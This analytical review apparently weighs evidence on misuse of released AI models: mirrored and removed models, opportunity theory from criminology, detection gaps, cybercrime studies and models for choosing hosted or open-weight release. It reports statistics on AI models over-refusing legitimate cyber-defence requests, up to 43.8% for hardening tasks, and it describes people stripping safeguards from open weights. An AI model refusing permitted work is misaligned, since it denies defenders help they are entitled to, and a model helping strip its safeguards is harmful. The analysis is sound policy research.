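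*Monet* reports less encouraging results. Wang and colleagues found 997 models that Civitai had removed but that people could still get from the archive with no content policy. They also report that 41% of all the models they found were mirrored from one site to another, but 85% of those mirrored models are in that archive, which holds nothing else. On the other seven sites, the share is about 9%. The count of 997 also isn't enough to judge how well removal works, because Wang and colleagues didn't count the banned models that have disappeared everywhere.

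The archive added nearly four-fifths of its new models for April 2025 on 24 April, the day after Civitai announced stricter content rules. New uploads of such models to Civitai fell only slightly, from 451 in April to 446 in May. Users seem to have reacted quickly by making backups rather than moving elsewhere.

About a quarter of the archive's entries link to backups on Hugging Face, which could delete them. There, 424 accounts had stored the files in 942 repositories. Most of these repositories had no description, so moderators who rely on user reports would have trouble noticing them, but a company could feasibly inspect all 942.

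Hugging Face has so far removed such models unevenly. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 it still hosted more than 6,500 language models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes a European watchdog's test that month, in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt. Only 3% of the tools had any moderation.

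The best-known removal of stripped language models is hard to interpret. The second-largest redistributor in the 10a Labs study disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 compressed copies it had made, after the researchers had collected their data. Garcia and colleagues say copies of those models remain elsewhere, but they don't report how many they could still find. They also argue that action against the few large redistributors would have more effect than action against producers. That seems right in the short run, but their work is largely automated and needs no special expertise, so others could take over if demand stayed high.

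*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) is a better-designed study, but it concerns a site that shared deepfake pornography rather than models. The site, one of the best known of its kind, shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the US House of Representatives passed a law against non-consensual sexual images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tracked three other forums after these events. For each forum, they used a method called synthetic control, combining sections without deepfakes to estimate how the deepfake sections would have grown if neither event had happened.

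Deepfake activity rose above the estimate on all three forums. One gained 737 more posts a week than estimated and 111 more new contributors. Another had 103 more posts of AI-generated material a week than estimated, though two related categories showed no significant change. The third, where most threads were requests for fake sexual images, gained about 3,300 posts a week.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shutdown and the new law mainly moved activity to other sites, but the timing makes this uncertain. Activity on the first forum began rising in March, before either event and around the time a British online safety law began to take effect. The third forum had been offline for 11 days in April. The size of the rise is also hard to explain by migration alone. The closed site had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week if evenly spread, and the first forum's gain was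 more than five times that. Better tools or publicity about the law may have attracted new people. The study is good evidence that closing one large site didn't reduce activity on the others, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the increase.

None of these studies measures how many people gave up after a removal, which is what a developer would most like to know. But they suggest that removing a model from one site achieves more when other hosts act on the removal too. Wang and colleagues recommend that sites share hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file, so that each can recognise a model another has removed. This would work well against adapters that people re-upload unchanged, and two of the repositories behind the archive appeared to hold the same 9,982 files. It would work less well for language models, because compressing a model changes its files and therefore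 its hash. A developer could help by compressing known stripped versions in the common formats and giving hosts the hashes, but anyone who retrained the model slightly would produce a file whose hash wouldn't be on the hosts' lists.

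## Estimating misuse opportunity that cannot be observed

Published copies and applications show what some people have already done with a model. To choose a release condition, a developer also needs to know how many people would misuse the model if it were cheap and easy enough. Many of them will never upload anything, and some haven't yet thought of misusing the model. Criminologists have faced a similar problem since the 1970s, when some began to study the situations that make crime easy as well as the people who commit it.

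### Opportunity as a cause of crime

*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998), a report for the British Home Office, brought this work together. It draws partly on routine activity theory, which holds that crimes such as theft happen only when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is around. A guardian can be anyone whose presence would discourage the crime, such as a neighbour. Crime can therefore rise even if the number of offenders does not. Burglary rose in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, as electronic goods became lighter and more homes stood empty during the day. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television on sale.

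Situational crime prevention applies this idea by increasing the effort or risk of a crime, reducing its reward, or making it harder to excuse. Friction, as defined here, covers effort and risk. A company that checks requests to its hosted model acts as a guardian, while a model running on a private computer has no guardian. Like the lighter television, an open release can make a crime practical for people who wouldn't otherwise have bothered, even though it doesn't give them the motive.

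Felson and Clarke also stress that opportunities are specific to each crime. People who steal cars for joyrides look for different cars, in different places, from people who steal them for parts. A reviewer therefore can't use an estimate of the opportunity for phishing to judge the opportunity for hacking.

Critics of situational prevention argued that blocking one opportunity would only move the crime elsewhere, which criminologists call displacement. Evaluations have usually found little displacement and have never found it to be complete. Felson and Clarke give the example of motorcycle theft in Germany, which fell sharply after the country began enforcing its helmet law in 1980, apparently because a thief riding without a helmet was easy to spot. Car and bicycle thefts showed little sign of a matching rise.

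Displacement is more likely when an alternative is easy to reach. POP Center's *Step 12*, a guide for police, suggests predicting it by looking for the easiest change an offender could make. *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) proposed comparing crimes by the mix of opportunities, drawbacks and benefits each involves. A motorcycle thief who switches to cars needs different skills and somewhere to hide a car, whereas someone who can't get one language model may only need to download another.

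Evidence from an online criminal market suggests that displacement there can be fast. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, studied police action against services that, for a few dollars a month, flood a victim's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. In December 2022 police seized 49 web addresses belonging to the 48 largest services. More than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors, so many customers didn't follow them to their new addresses. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% for at most six weeks. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had hardly any effect.

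Withholding a model could similarly deter some casual users until they find something else. Risk may be easier to influence than supply. Vu and colleagues describe an earlier British campaign that spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning people that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended.

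### A formal definition

Opportunity depends on how many people might misuse a model, what they would gain, and the cheapest way for them to do it:

opportunity = sum over actor classes of (number of actors × share for whom the misuse is worth its cheapest cost)

cheapest cost = the lower of the model's friction and the cost of a substitute

Suppose one class consists of 1,000 small-time criminals. Of these, 4% expect to gain more than $2,520 from the misuse, 10% more than $1,000 and 40% more than $300. A substitute costs $1,000. The model's friction is $2,520 for hosted fine-tuning, as in the earlier example, and $300 for an open download once someone has shared an altered copy.

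| Release option | Model's friction | Substitute's cost | Cheapest cost | Criminals for whom misuse is worthwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | None available | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | $2,520 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| Open download | $300 | $1,000 | $300 | 400 |

Hosted fine-tuning adds no one here, because these criminals would rather use the substitute. The open download adds 300 people. If another developer's release cut the substitute's cost to $300, every row would be 400 and this developer's release would add no one. That would reassure the developer, even though 300 more people than before would find the misuse worthwhile.

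The formula counts people rather than crimes. Felson and Clarke point out that a shop where stealing is easy attracts more thieves and also lets each one steal more. A model can likewise let one person run hundreds of frauds. A reviewer can account for this by multiplying the number of people in each class by the number of crimes each person would commit and the harm each crime would cause, but those two numbers are also unknown.

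People also act on the consequences they expect from a crime. If criminals believe that a host catches everyone, even poor checks will deter them.

### What lower friction implies

A reviewer can sometimes rank two release options without knowing how many potential misusers there are. Suppose that option A's friction is no higher than option B's for every actor. The cheapest cost under A can't then be higher than under B, because each actor can use the same substitute either way. Anyone who finds the misuse worthwhile under B must also find it worthwhile under A. In symbols, with F for friction and C for the substitute's cost:

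F(A) ≤ F(B) → lower of F(A) and C ≤ lower of F(B) and C → opportunity(A) ≥ opportunity(B)

If two release options involve the same people, gains and substitutes, the one with less friction for everyone therefore creates at least as much opportunity for misuse. A heavily advertised chatbot might not meet this condition, because it could reach people who would never have looked for a model to download.

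The argument doesn't show how much opportunity increases. In the example, moving from hosted fine-tuning to an open download cuts friction by 88%, but the number of people it adds depends on how many expect to gain between $300 and $1,000. Opportunity rises from zero to 1,000 if all 1,000 criminals are in that range, and doesn't change if none are. The developer would measure the same friction in both cases.

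The ranking can also fail when different people find different options easier to misuse. Consider a hosted model with weak checks and an open model so large that it needs an expensive server. An amateur will find the hosted model easier. An expert who can rent a server may prefer the open one, because no host can cut off their access. Suppose 3% of amateurs and 20% of experts would find the hosted model worth misusing, compared with 0.5% and 80% for the open one.

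| People who might misuse the model | Hosted, weak checks | Open, very large |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 amateurs and 200 experts | 300 + 40 = 340 | 50 + 160 = 210 |
| 2,000 amateurs and 200 experts | 60 + 40 = 100 | 10 + 160 = 170 |

The hosted model creates more opportunity if there are 10,000 amateurs, but the open model creates more if there are 2,000. Differences in how much harm each user does can also reverse the order. With 10,000 amateurs, if each expert does ten times as much damage as an amateur, the totals become 700 for the hosted model and 1,650 for the open one.

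Something like the hosted case has already happened with Grok's image editor, which people misused on a large scale even though open image models without working safeguards had been available for years. The ranking argument applies only after someone has measured or estimated friction separately for each class of actor.

### Why known cases may not settle the order

When friction can't rank two options, it's tempting to count known cases of misuse. But a count of known cases also depends on how many cases go unnoticed:

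actual cases = known cases ÷ share detected

Suppose investigators know of 100 cases involving a hosted model and 20 involving an open one. The detection shares below are invented.

| Model | Known cases | Share detected | Actual cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted | 100 | 50% | 200 |
| Open | 20 | 20% | 100 |
| Open | 20 | 10% | 200 |
| Open | 20 | 2% | 1,000 |

The open model could have anywhere from 100 to 1,000 actual cases, compared with 200 for the hosted one. It has more than the hosted model if less than 10% of its cases are detected, and nobody knows whether that is true. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), which deals with a similar gap in accident reports, uses a method from economics called partial identification and recommends giving a range that widens with the share of cases that may have gone unreported. The estimate for the open model should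 likewise be given as the full range.

The detection share is probably lower for open weights because, as Tse and colleagues note, monitoring passes to the sites that distribute a model and the companies that build on it. But the hosted model's 50% is a guess too. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) tested commercial tools for spotting harmful requests, but it had no access to the main AI companies' own systems and reported no known public evaluation of them. If the hosted share is anywhere from 20% to 80%, the hosted model's actual cases could number from 125 to 500.

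Investigators also have to know which model a criminal used. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* that incident reports rarely identify the model. The researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute and consulted law enforcement, so they would probably have found better records if these were easy to get.

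A public database can obscure the extent of misuse. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures and attacks involving AI agents, warns that its counts depend on who publishes. A single research site supplied the largest block of entries, and companies that disclose problems look worse than companies that don't. The registry also counts each malware campaign as one entry, regardless of the number of victims.

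Finding no cases is only slightly more informative. If monitoring has a 2% chance of detecting each case, the chance that it misses all of 150 cases is about 5% (0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048). If it has a 50% chance of detecting each case, it would miss all of five cases only about 3% of the time. A developer could therefore take some comfort from finding no misuse of a closely monitored hosted model, but much less from finding no misuse of an open model.

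It also helps to decide in advance what a low count would mean. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), which describes a Chinese national system for identifying AI agents, commits to treating any future count of zero as ambiguous, since the system might have deterred misuse, be too new to have attracted any, or have too few users. OpenAI's failure to find clear misuse of GPT-2 was similarly ambiguous.

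### Putting a dollar figure on release conditions

Some researchers try to estimate harm directly. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, published a model in July 2026 that converts a hacking test into a yearly cost for each release condition. For each type of attack, they calculate:

expected harm = number of attacks × chance of success × harm per success

The calculation starts with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year without AI, and divides this among ten types of attack. For stolen passwords, it assumes 80 million attacks a year, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success, which comes to $80 billion. It then assumes that AI adds 20% more attacks and that 12% of the extra ones succeed. The added harm is 16 million × 12% × $10,000 = $19.2 billion.

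Across all ten types, they estimate the added harm at $67.9 billion a year if anyone can use the model through a public API. They assume the model is as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts in 2026. They scale the figure up or down for other release conditions.

| Release condition | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
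| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Public API | 1 | $67.9 billion |
| API with stronger safety filters | 0.45–0.60, depending on the attacker | $39.3 billion |
| API for vetted users | 0.001–0.09, depending on the attacker | $0.32 billion |
| Internal use | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues use a benchmark of $1 billion, a figure from California's AI safety law. To stay below it, a developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% (1 ÷ 67.9) of what a public API allows. They present this as a target for auditors to check and don't say that any existing vetting scheme meets it. The comparison is loose because the law refers to the damage from a single incident, while their figure is the total damage from a year of mostly small crimes.

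The multipliers are the model's weakest input. Anterola and colleagues call them "uncited author priors", meaning they chose the numbers without a source. Their model can't show that open weights are riskier than an API, because they assumed this when they set the multiplier at 2 for open weights and 1 for an API. They also use 2 for every class of attacker, from amateurs to governments, which rules out cases where open weights are harder than an API for amateurs to misuse but easier for experts.

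Contrary to what they say, the 1.5% target doesn't depend on these multipliers, because the public API's multiplier in their formula is 1 by definition. The target depends on the $67.9 billion, which rises and falls with the estimate for all cybercrime. That estimate could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion, so the target could be anywhere from about 7% to 0.7%.

The bigger problem for a release decision is that the paper's risk model measures added harm against a world without AI, but criminals already have AI models. By the paper's figures, an AI model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion in harm. If criminals already had a substitute as capable as that one, releasing the stronger model would add only the remaining $18 billion, and the target would be 5.6% instead of 1.5%.

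The model also leaves out how AI helps defenders. Anterola and colleagues tested this by assuming that defenders cancel out all the extra harm from less skilled attackers, and the total was still about $18 billion. Their broad conclusion, that public access to such a model could add more than $1 billion of harm a year, therefore holds under many changes to the inputs. But it isn't enough for a developer to choose a release condition, because the estimated harm is far above the threshold for every option except vetted access and internal use.

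The model is most useful as a list of what to measure. It breaks each multiplier into five factors: how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, how often they escape detection and how much leaks by other routes. A developer could measure some of these for its own service, for example by testing how often its identity checks accept a false identity.

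### Cybercrime before and after ChatGPT

Another approach is to look for a change in crime when a model comes out. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, compared reports of cybercrime before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to the period before an event and checks whether the numbers jump or change direction afterwards:

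weekly reports = starting level + trend × weeks + jump at release + change in trend × weeks since release

They applied it to two public reporting sites. AbuseIPDB collects the internet addresses of computers that people report for attacks or spam, and Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams.

| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Period | January 2022 to October 2023 | January 2021 to October 2023 |
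| Total reports | 464 million | 281,115 |
| Weekly growth before the release | 14,110 | 4.2 |
| Jump at the release, in reports per week | 1.12 million | 722 |
| 95% confidence interval for the jump | 0.63–1.61 million | 416–1,028 |
| Change in weekly growth afterwards | −16,670 | +10.2 |

The jumps were about 24% above the earlier trend for AbuseIPDB and 76% for Chainabuse. Both remained statistically significant when Luu and Samuel adjusted for changes in the price of Bitcoin and allowed each week's number to depend on the previous week's, but the faster growth in cryptocurrency scams after the release did not.

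Luu and Samuel warn against reading these results as proof of causation, and several other explanations are possible. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, less than three weeks before ChatGPT's release, and scammers may have targeted its worried customers. Adjusting for Bitcoin's price wouldn't fully account for that. The police seizures that Vu and colleagues studied came two weeks after ChatGPT's release and probably reduced some kinds of attack.

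The number of reports also depends on how many people report. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB, so a few large new members could raise its count without any increase in attacks. *Quantifying Automation Risk* gives a formula, the E-value, for how strongly an unmeasured factor would have to be linked to both the event and the outcome to explain a result:

E-value = ratio + √(ratio × (ratio − 1))

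For AbuseIPDB the ratio is about 1.24, which gives an E-value of about 1.8. This isn't very high. Another change in exactly the same week would only have had to raise reports by 24% to produce the same ratio.

The timing is also odd, because the equation tests for an immediate jump, but criminals would have needed time to try a new chatbot and build it into their work. It seems unlikely that ChatGPT caused more than a million extra addresses a week to be blacklisted almost at once. Luu and Samuel call the later decline in the AbuseIPDB trend trivial, but by the end of the following 48 weeks it lowers the weekly count by roughly 800,000 reports, or about 70% of the jump. The decline is uncertain too, so the data don't show whether the increase lasted.

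Even if ChatGPT did cause the increase, a developer couldn't use the study to choose between hosting a model and releasing its weights, because ChatGPT was a hosted service and Luu and Samuel don't compare it with an open release. Stability AI had already released an open image model that August, which falls in the study's "before" period. A more useful study would follow many releases of both kinds and include crimes that the models couldn't have helped with. If those crimes rose as well, the models probably weren't the cause.

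### Tests a proxy should pass

Developers can't observe misuse opportunity, so they will still have to use proxies. Before using one, they can check whether it changes with opportunity or with something else.

| Test | How to run it | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Does it respond when misuse gets easier or harder? | Compare it before and after a removal or a new tool | Uploads of stripped language models rose sharply in late 2025, after the growth in applications had already begun |
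| Does it stay steady when nothing relevant changes? | Repeat the analysis with arbitrary dates and unrelated crimes | Luu and Samuel report no such check |
| Does it depend on who is looking? | Compare it with the number of people reporting | One site supplied the largest block of entries in *The Agent Incident Registry* |
| Does it catch a similar share of cases under each release condition? | Plant harmless test cases and count how many turn up | Nobody can monitor open weights on private computers |
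| Does it identify the model? | Check a sample of cases by hand | Mai and colleagues found that incident reports rarely do |

The number of uploads does badly on the first of these tests, because the growth in applications that *Uncensored Open-weight Models* recorded seems to have followed easier installation rather than the number of uploads. A developer that tracked uploads would have seen that growth late and might have attributed it to the wrong cause.

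Planting test cases is the most direct way to learn how much misuse a developer misses. Suppose a developer pays testers to open 200 accounts on its hosted model and imitate fraudsters. If its monitoring flags 90 of them, it detects about 45% of such accounts, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. Real criminals probably hide better than paid testers, so the developer likely detects a smaller share of them.

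For open weights, testers could upload harmless altered copies under vague names and see how many the developer finds. Tse and colleagues describe techniques that would help with the search, such as inferring which original model a copy came from and hiding a mark in the weights that can survive later changes. People can defeat both with some effort, and neither can find a copy that its owner never shares.

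Two separate searches can also be used to estimate the total number of misused copies, including those both searches missed. Suppose one team finds 60 misused copies and another finds 40, of which 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 60, or 20%. If it also found 20% of all misused copies, there are about 200 in total (40 ÷ 0.2). Biologists use this method to count animals. It works only if every copy is about equally easy to find. Copies on private computers are harder to find, so the real number would be higher.

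Some developers may prefer a proxy they can measure before release. Mai and colleagues tested how much 14 language models helped with romance scams, chief executive impersonation and identity theft. They sent each model a series of requests covering a whole fraud, from planning to avoiding detection, and scored the answers from 1 to 6. Across all the models, 5.6% of answers scored 4 or more for practical use, meaning a criminal could use them immediately. For two open-weight models with their safeguards removed, the figure was 22.5%.

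This proxy identifies the model, doesn't depend on anyone reporting a crime, and responds clearly when safeguards are missing. But it measures how useful a model is to someone who has already decided to commit fraud, so a fourfold increase in useful answers doesn't mean four times as many fraudsters. The scores can help a reviewer estimate friction and what a criminal would gain, but not how many people are in each class or what those people could use instead.

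A proxy that passes these tests for a hosted model may fail them after an open release. While the model is hosted, the developer can compare the proxy with its logs and with planted cases. Once people can download the weights, its logs no longer cover every user, and the same number of known cases may reflect many more actual cases. A developer that hosts the model first can learn which proxies work during that period, but it would need to test them again after releasing the weights.

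## Choosing a release condition when the measures are incomplete

A developer may have friction estimates for several kinds of actor and a few proxies for opportunity, but it has to choose a release condition without knowing how many people would misuse the model. It can start by listing everything the choice depends on, measured or not, and seeing which option does best under different assumptions. Commey built a mathematical model for this purpose.

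### Four policies and three groups of people

Commey starts with a finished AI model that could help both attackers and defenders, and compares four policies.

| Policy | What happens |
|---|---|
| Controlled access | The developer hosts the model or limits it to approved users, and doesn't publish the weights |
| Defender-first window | Selected defenders get the model now, and everyone gets the weights later |
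| Safeguarded open weights | Anyone can download the weights now, with default safeguards |
| Minimally restricted open weights | Anyone can download the weights now, with few safeguards |

The policies affect sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic adversaries and defenders. Defenders are the many separate people and organisations that protect software, including open-source maintainers.

Under controlled access, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each need time to find an adequate substitute. Commey treats this time as random, with the same chance of success at every moment of the search. Waiting times of this kind follow an exponential distribution:

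chance of still having no substitute = e^(−rate × years)

average wait in years = 1 ÷ rate

In Commey's baseline, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at 0.70, so their average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of adversaries and 50% of defenders would have a substitute. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them. The two searches are also independent, which excludes the common case where another developer publishes a good open model and everyone gets a substitute on the same day.

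### Why restriction can favour adversaries

To compare the two groups, Commey adds up how long each would have access to the model or a substitute, and gives less weight to access in the distant future. At the baseline discount rate of 35% a year, permanent access starting today is worth 1 ÷ 0.35 = 2.86 years. Someone who first has to wait T years gets only a fraction of that, e^(−0.35 × T). Averaged over all the possible waits, the fraction is the group's rate divided by its rate plus the discount rate:

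discounted years of access = (1 ÷ discount rate) × rate ÷ (rate + discount rate)

This is 2.86 × 0.95 ÷ 1.30 = 2.09 years for adversaries and 2.86 × 0.70 ÷ 1.05 = 1.90 years for defenders. The fraction rises with the rate, because adding 0.35 to a large number is a smaller proportional change than adding it to a small one. So whatever the discount rate, restriction gives adversaries more access than defenders exactly when adversaries find substitutes faster.

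Publishing the weights would give both groups the full 2.86 years. Defenders would gain 0.95 years and adversaries 0.77. This difference favors publishing, but the calculation leaves out the opportunists, who have few other ways to get such a model. If they almost never found a substitute, they would gain nearly all of the 2.86 years.

The model may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In Commey's example, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders (rates of 2 and 0.5), but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. After one year, release has added 5 × e^(−2) = 0.68 units of capability to adversaries and e^(−0.5) = 0.61 to defenders. Defenders' access also doesn't protect anyone until they have used it to fix something.

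In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, the faster adversaries find substitutes, the better open release looks relative to control. As their speed increases, the choice therefore switches from control to release at most once. If opportunistic misuse is severe enough, it never switches, because control is better even against adversaries who find a substitute immediately.

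The case for release is clearest when the adversary a developer most fears already has an equally good model, because restriction then does nothing to that adversary. On Commey's baseline figures, which are in arbitrary units, safeguarded open weights would bring 0.26 a year more in ordinary benefits than controlled access, but also 0.21 a year more in opportunistic misuse. The permanent loss from giving up control of the weights is equivalent to another 0.13 a year. Release is then worthwhile if defenders can use the model to prevent at least 0.08 a year of harm (0.21 + 0.13 − 0.26). Even here, the answer depends on opportunistic misuse, the quantity developers know least about.

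### How much of a head start defenders get

A defender-first window is meant to get protection in place before attackers have the model. It works for a given defender only if that defender finishes deploying protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. If deployment times are also exponential, the chance of this is:

chance of a head start = deployment rate ÷ (deployment rate + adversary rate) × (1 − e^(−(deployment rate + adversary rate) × window))

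Suppose the deployment rate is 0.5 a year (two years on average for defenders), the adversary rate is 4 a year (three months on average), and the window is one year. The chance that defenders deploy first within the window is (0.5 ÷ 4.5) × (1 − e^(−4.5)) = 0.111 × 0.989, or about 11.0%. A window that never closed would raise it only to 11.1%. If defenders could also deploy in three months on average, their chance with the same one-year window would be 50%. Money spent on helping defenders deploy faster would therefore raise their chance far more than a longer window would.

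The best-known example is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its roughly 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in about a month, and that progress now depends on how quickly people can check, disclose and patch them. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) objects that almost none of the flaws had a patch yet, and that Anthropic hadn't published enough detail for outsiders to understand why. A large backlog after one month isn't surprising, but the number of flaws found is a poor measure of how well a head start is working. Commey recommends tying an early-access window to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems.

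A second model is more favourable to the idea. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) treats each flaw as a race between defender and attacker. The defender has to find the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker has to find the flaw and write an attack, or work backwards from the patch. A better AI model speeds up both sides but doesn't make users install patches sooner. When both sides moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders ended up only slightly better off.

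Giving defenders the new model first worked better. For each of four model upgrades, Landolt and colleagues drew 150 sets of plausible inputs, and a defender-first period was the best policy in 80% to 95% of them. For the upgrade from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, their main estimate of the best length for this period was 168 days.

Those percentages probably overstate the case. Landolt and colleagues assume that attackers stay one model generation behind for the whole window, with no chance of finding a substitute. Leading open models have recently trailed closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, so some attackers could catch up in less than 168 days. GPT-5.1 supplied the inputs by playing five imaginary experts. In their model, "public release" means only that both sides get access, so their results can't help a developer choose between a public API and open weights.

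Commey's formula can still give an estimate when data on substitutes are missing. Suppose attackers take five months on average to find a substitute, and companies take 63 days on average to fix a flaw, the figure Landolt and colleagues use for how long users take to install patches. A 168-day window then gives companies a 69% chance of a head start. If the fix takes six months on average, the chance is 39%.

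### When removable safeguards are worth their cost

Anyone with the right skills can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so it may seem pointless to include them. Commey assumes that sophisticated adversaries always strip them, and asks whether they still do enough good by deterring opportunists. They also do some harm, because they get in the way of defenders. In the simplified version of the model, safeguards are worth including if:

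deterrence × opportunistic misuse + yearly value of the smaller permanent loss > share of defensive value blocked × defensive value + other benefits lost

Deterrence is the share of opportunistic misuse that the safeguards prevent. In the baseline, opportunistic misuse costs 0.62 a year, the safeguards block 13% of a defensive value of 1.5, and they also cost 0.06 in other benefits. The permanent loss is 0.14 smaller with safeguards, which is worth 0.14 × 0.35 = 0.049 a year. The formula needs one more number, for how much harm a unit of defensive capability prevents. Commey gives no baseline for it, but if it is 1:

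deterrence × 0.62 + 0.049 > 0.13 × 1.5 + 0.06

deterrence > 0.206 ÷ 0.62 = 33%

Safeguards are therefore worth including if they prevent about a third of opportunistic misuse, even though every expert can remove them. Commey assumes in the baseline that they prevent 62%.

The result is sensitive to how much the safeguards obstruct defenders, and there is some evidence on this. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 requests from a US student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional hackers. Every request had a legitimate purpose, but three AI models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, close to Commey's 13%. The table shows the formula's results with the study's refusal rates in place of the 13%.

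| Refusals measured for | Refusal rate | Deterrence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model | 6.6% | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 26% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% | 49% |
| Malware analysis, all three models | 34.3% | 85% |
| Making systems harder to attack, all three models | 43.8% | More than 100% |

For the last task, safeguards would do more harm than they prevent even if they stopped every opportunist, so a developer could relax them for that kind of request. Letting defenders explain themselves may not help, because requests that mentioned the competition or the user's authority were refused more often (21.8%) than those that didn't (11.6%).

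A refusal rate is only a rough measure of lost value. Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals, and a person can often get help by rephrasing a request. With open weights, a defender can also switch to a copy with the refusals removed. An opportunist can do the same, which is why deterrence is harder to estimate than lost value. A developer could get a first estimate of deterrence by asking people without technical skills to obtain forbidden help from an earlier open model, by any means they can find, and recording how many give up.

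### What 2,048 combinations of assumptions show

Commey also simulated a fuller version of the model, in which harm rises more steeply as attackers pull further ahead of defenders. In the baseline case, a defender-first window of 1.72 years did best, narrowly ahead of safeguarded open weights. The simulation allowed windows of at most two years, so Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation.

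The baseline is only one set of guesses, so Commey chose a range for each of 13 inputs, tested 2,048 combinations spread evenly across those ranges, and recorded which policy did best in each. Repeating this with wider ranges gave quite different results.

| Policy | Share of combinations where it does best | Share with wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguarded open weights | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defender-first window | 31.3% | 23.7% |
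| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The 43.6% in the first column is the share of combinations in which safeguarded open weights do best, not the probability that they are the right choice. The shares depend on where the ranges begin and end, not on how likely each combination is. Controlled access does best in 7.7% of combinations with the narrowest ranges and in more than four times that share with the widest, even though the evidence is the same in both cases.

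The results are more useful for showing which inputs matter. Controlled access does best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, and in 38.2% in the highest quarter. That share falls from 31.5% to 6.5% as the ordinary benefits of wider access increase. It falls less, from 25.3% to 12.9%, as adversaries find substitutes faster, so a reviewer who spends all the available time on substitutes would neglect inputs that have larger effects.

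Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured. One is the number of attackers who could act only with easy public access, and the harm they would do, which is close to what opportunity means here. Commey also assumes from the start that open weights bring at least as much ordinary benefit as controlled access, just as Anterola and colleagues fixed their multipliers in advance. If a hosted model served most users better, controlled access would be the best option more often.

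### Deciding with bounds

When researchers can't estimate a quantity as a single number, they can sometimes give a lower and an upper bound for it. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out several rules for choosing between options using such bounds. An invented example shows how the rules work.

A developer is choosing what to do with a model for the next two years. Hosting it would bring a net benefit of $25 million a year if few people misused it and $15 million a year if many did. Releasing open weights would bring $60 million a year if few people misused them. If many did, it would bring only $20 million a year, and altered copies would also cause a single permanent loss of $60 million. These figures should cover benefits and harms to everyone. Commey points out that a company's profits are a poor guide, because subscriptions can make restriction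 too attractive and the chance to set an industry standard can make openness too attractive.

| Option, over two years | Few would misuse it | Many would misuse it | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | $0 | $0 | $0 | $120 million |
| Host the model | $50 million | $30 million | $30 million | $70 million |
| Publish the weights now | $120 million | −$20 million | −$20 million | $50 million |

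One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every case and better in at least one. Hosting dominates internal use here, so the developer can drop internal use without knowing anything about opportunity. Dominance is the safest of the rules, but the developer can't use it to choose between hosting and publishing, because each is better in one of the two cases.

Under the worst-case rule, which economists call maximin, a developer chooses the option whose worst result is best. Here that is hosting, whose worst result is $30 million. The rule suits a developer that can't accept a large loss, but it doesn't count the $70 million the developer would give up by hosting if few people would misuse the weights. It also leaves little role for evidence. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) proves that in a large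 class of problems, a planner can satisfy the worst-case rule while ignoring all the data.

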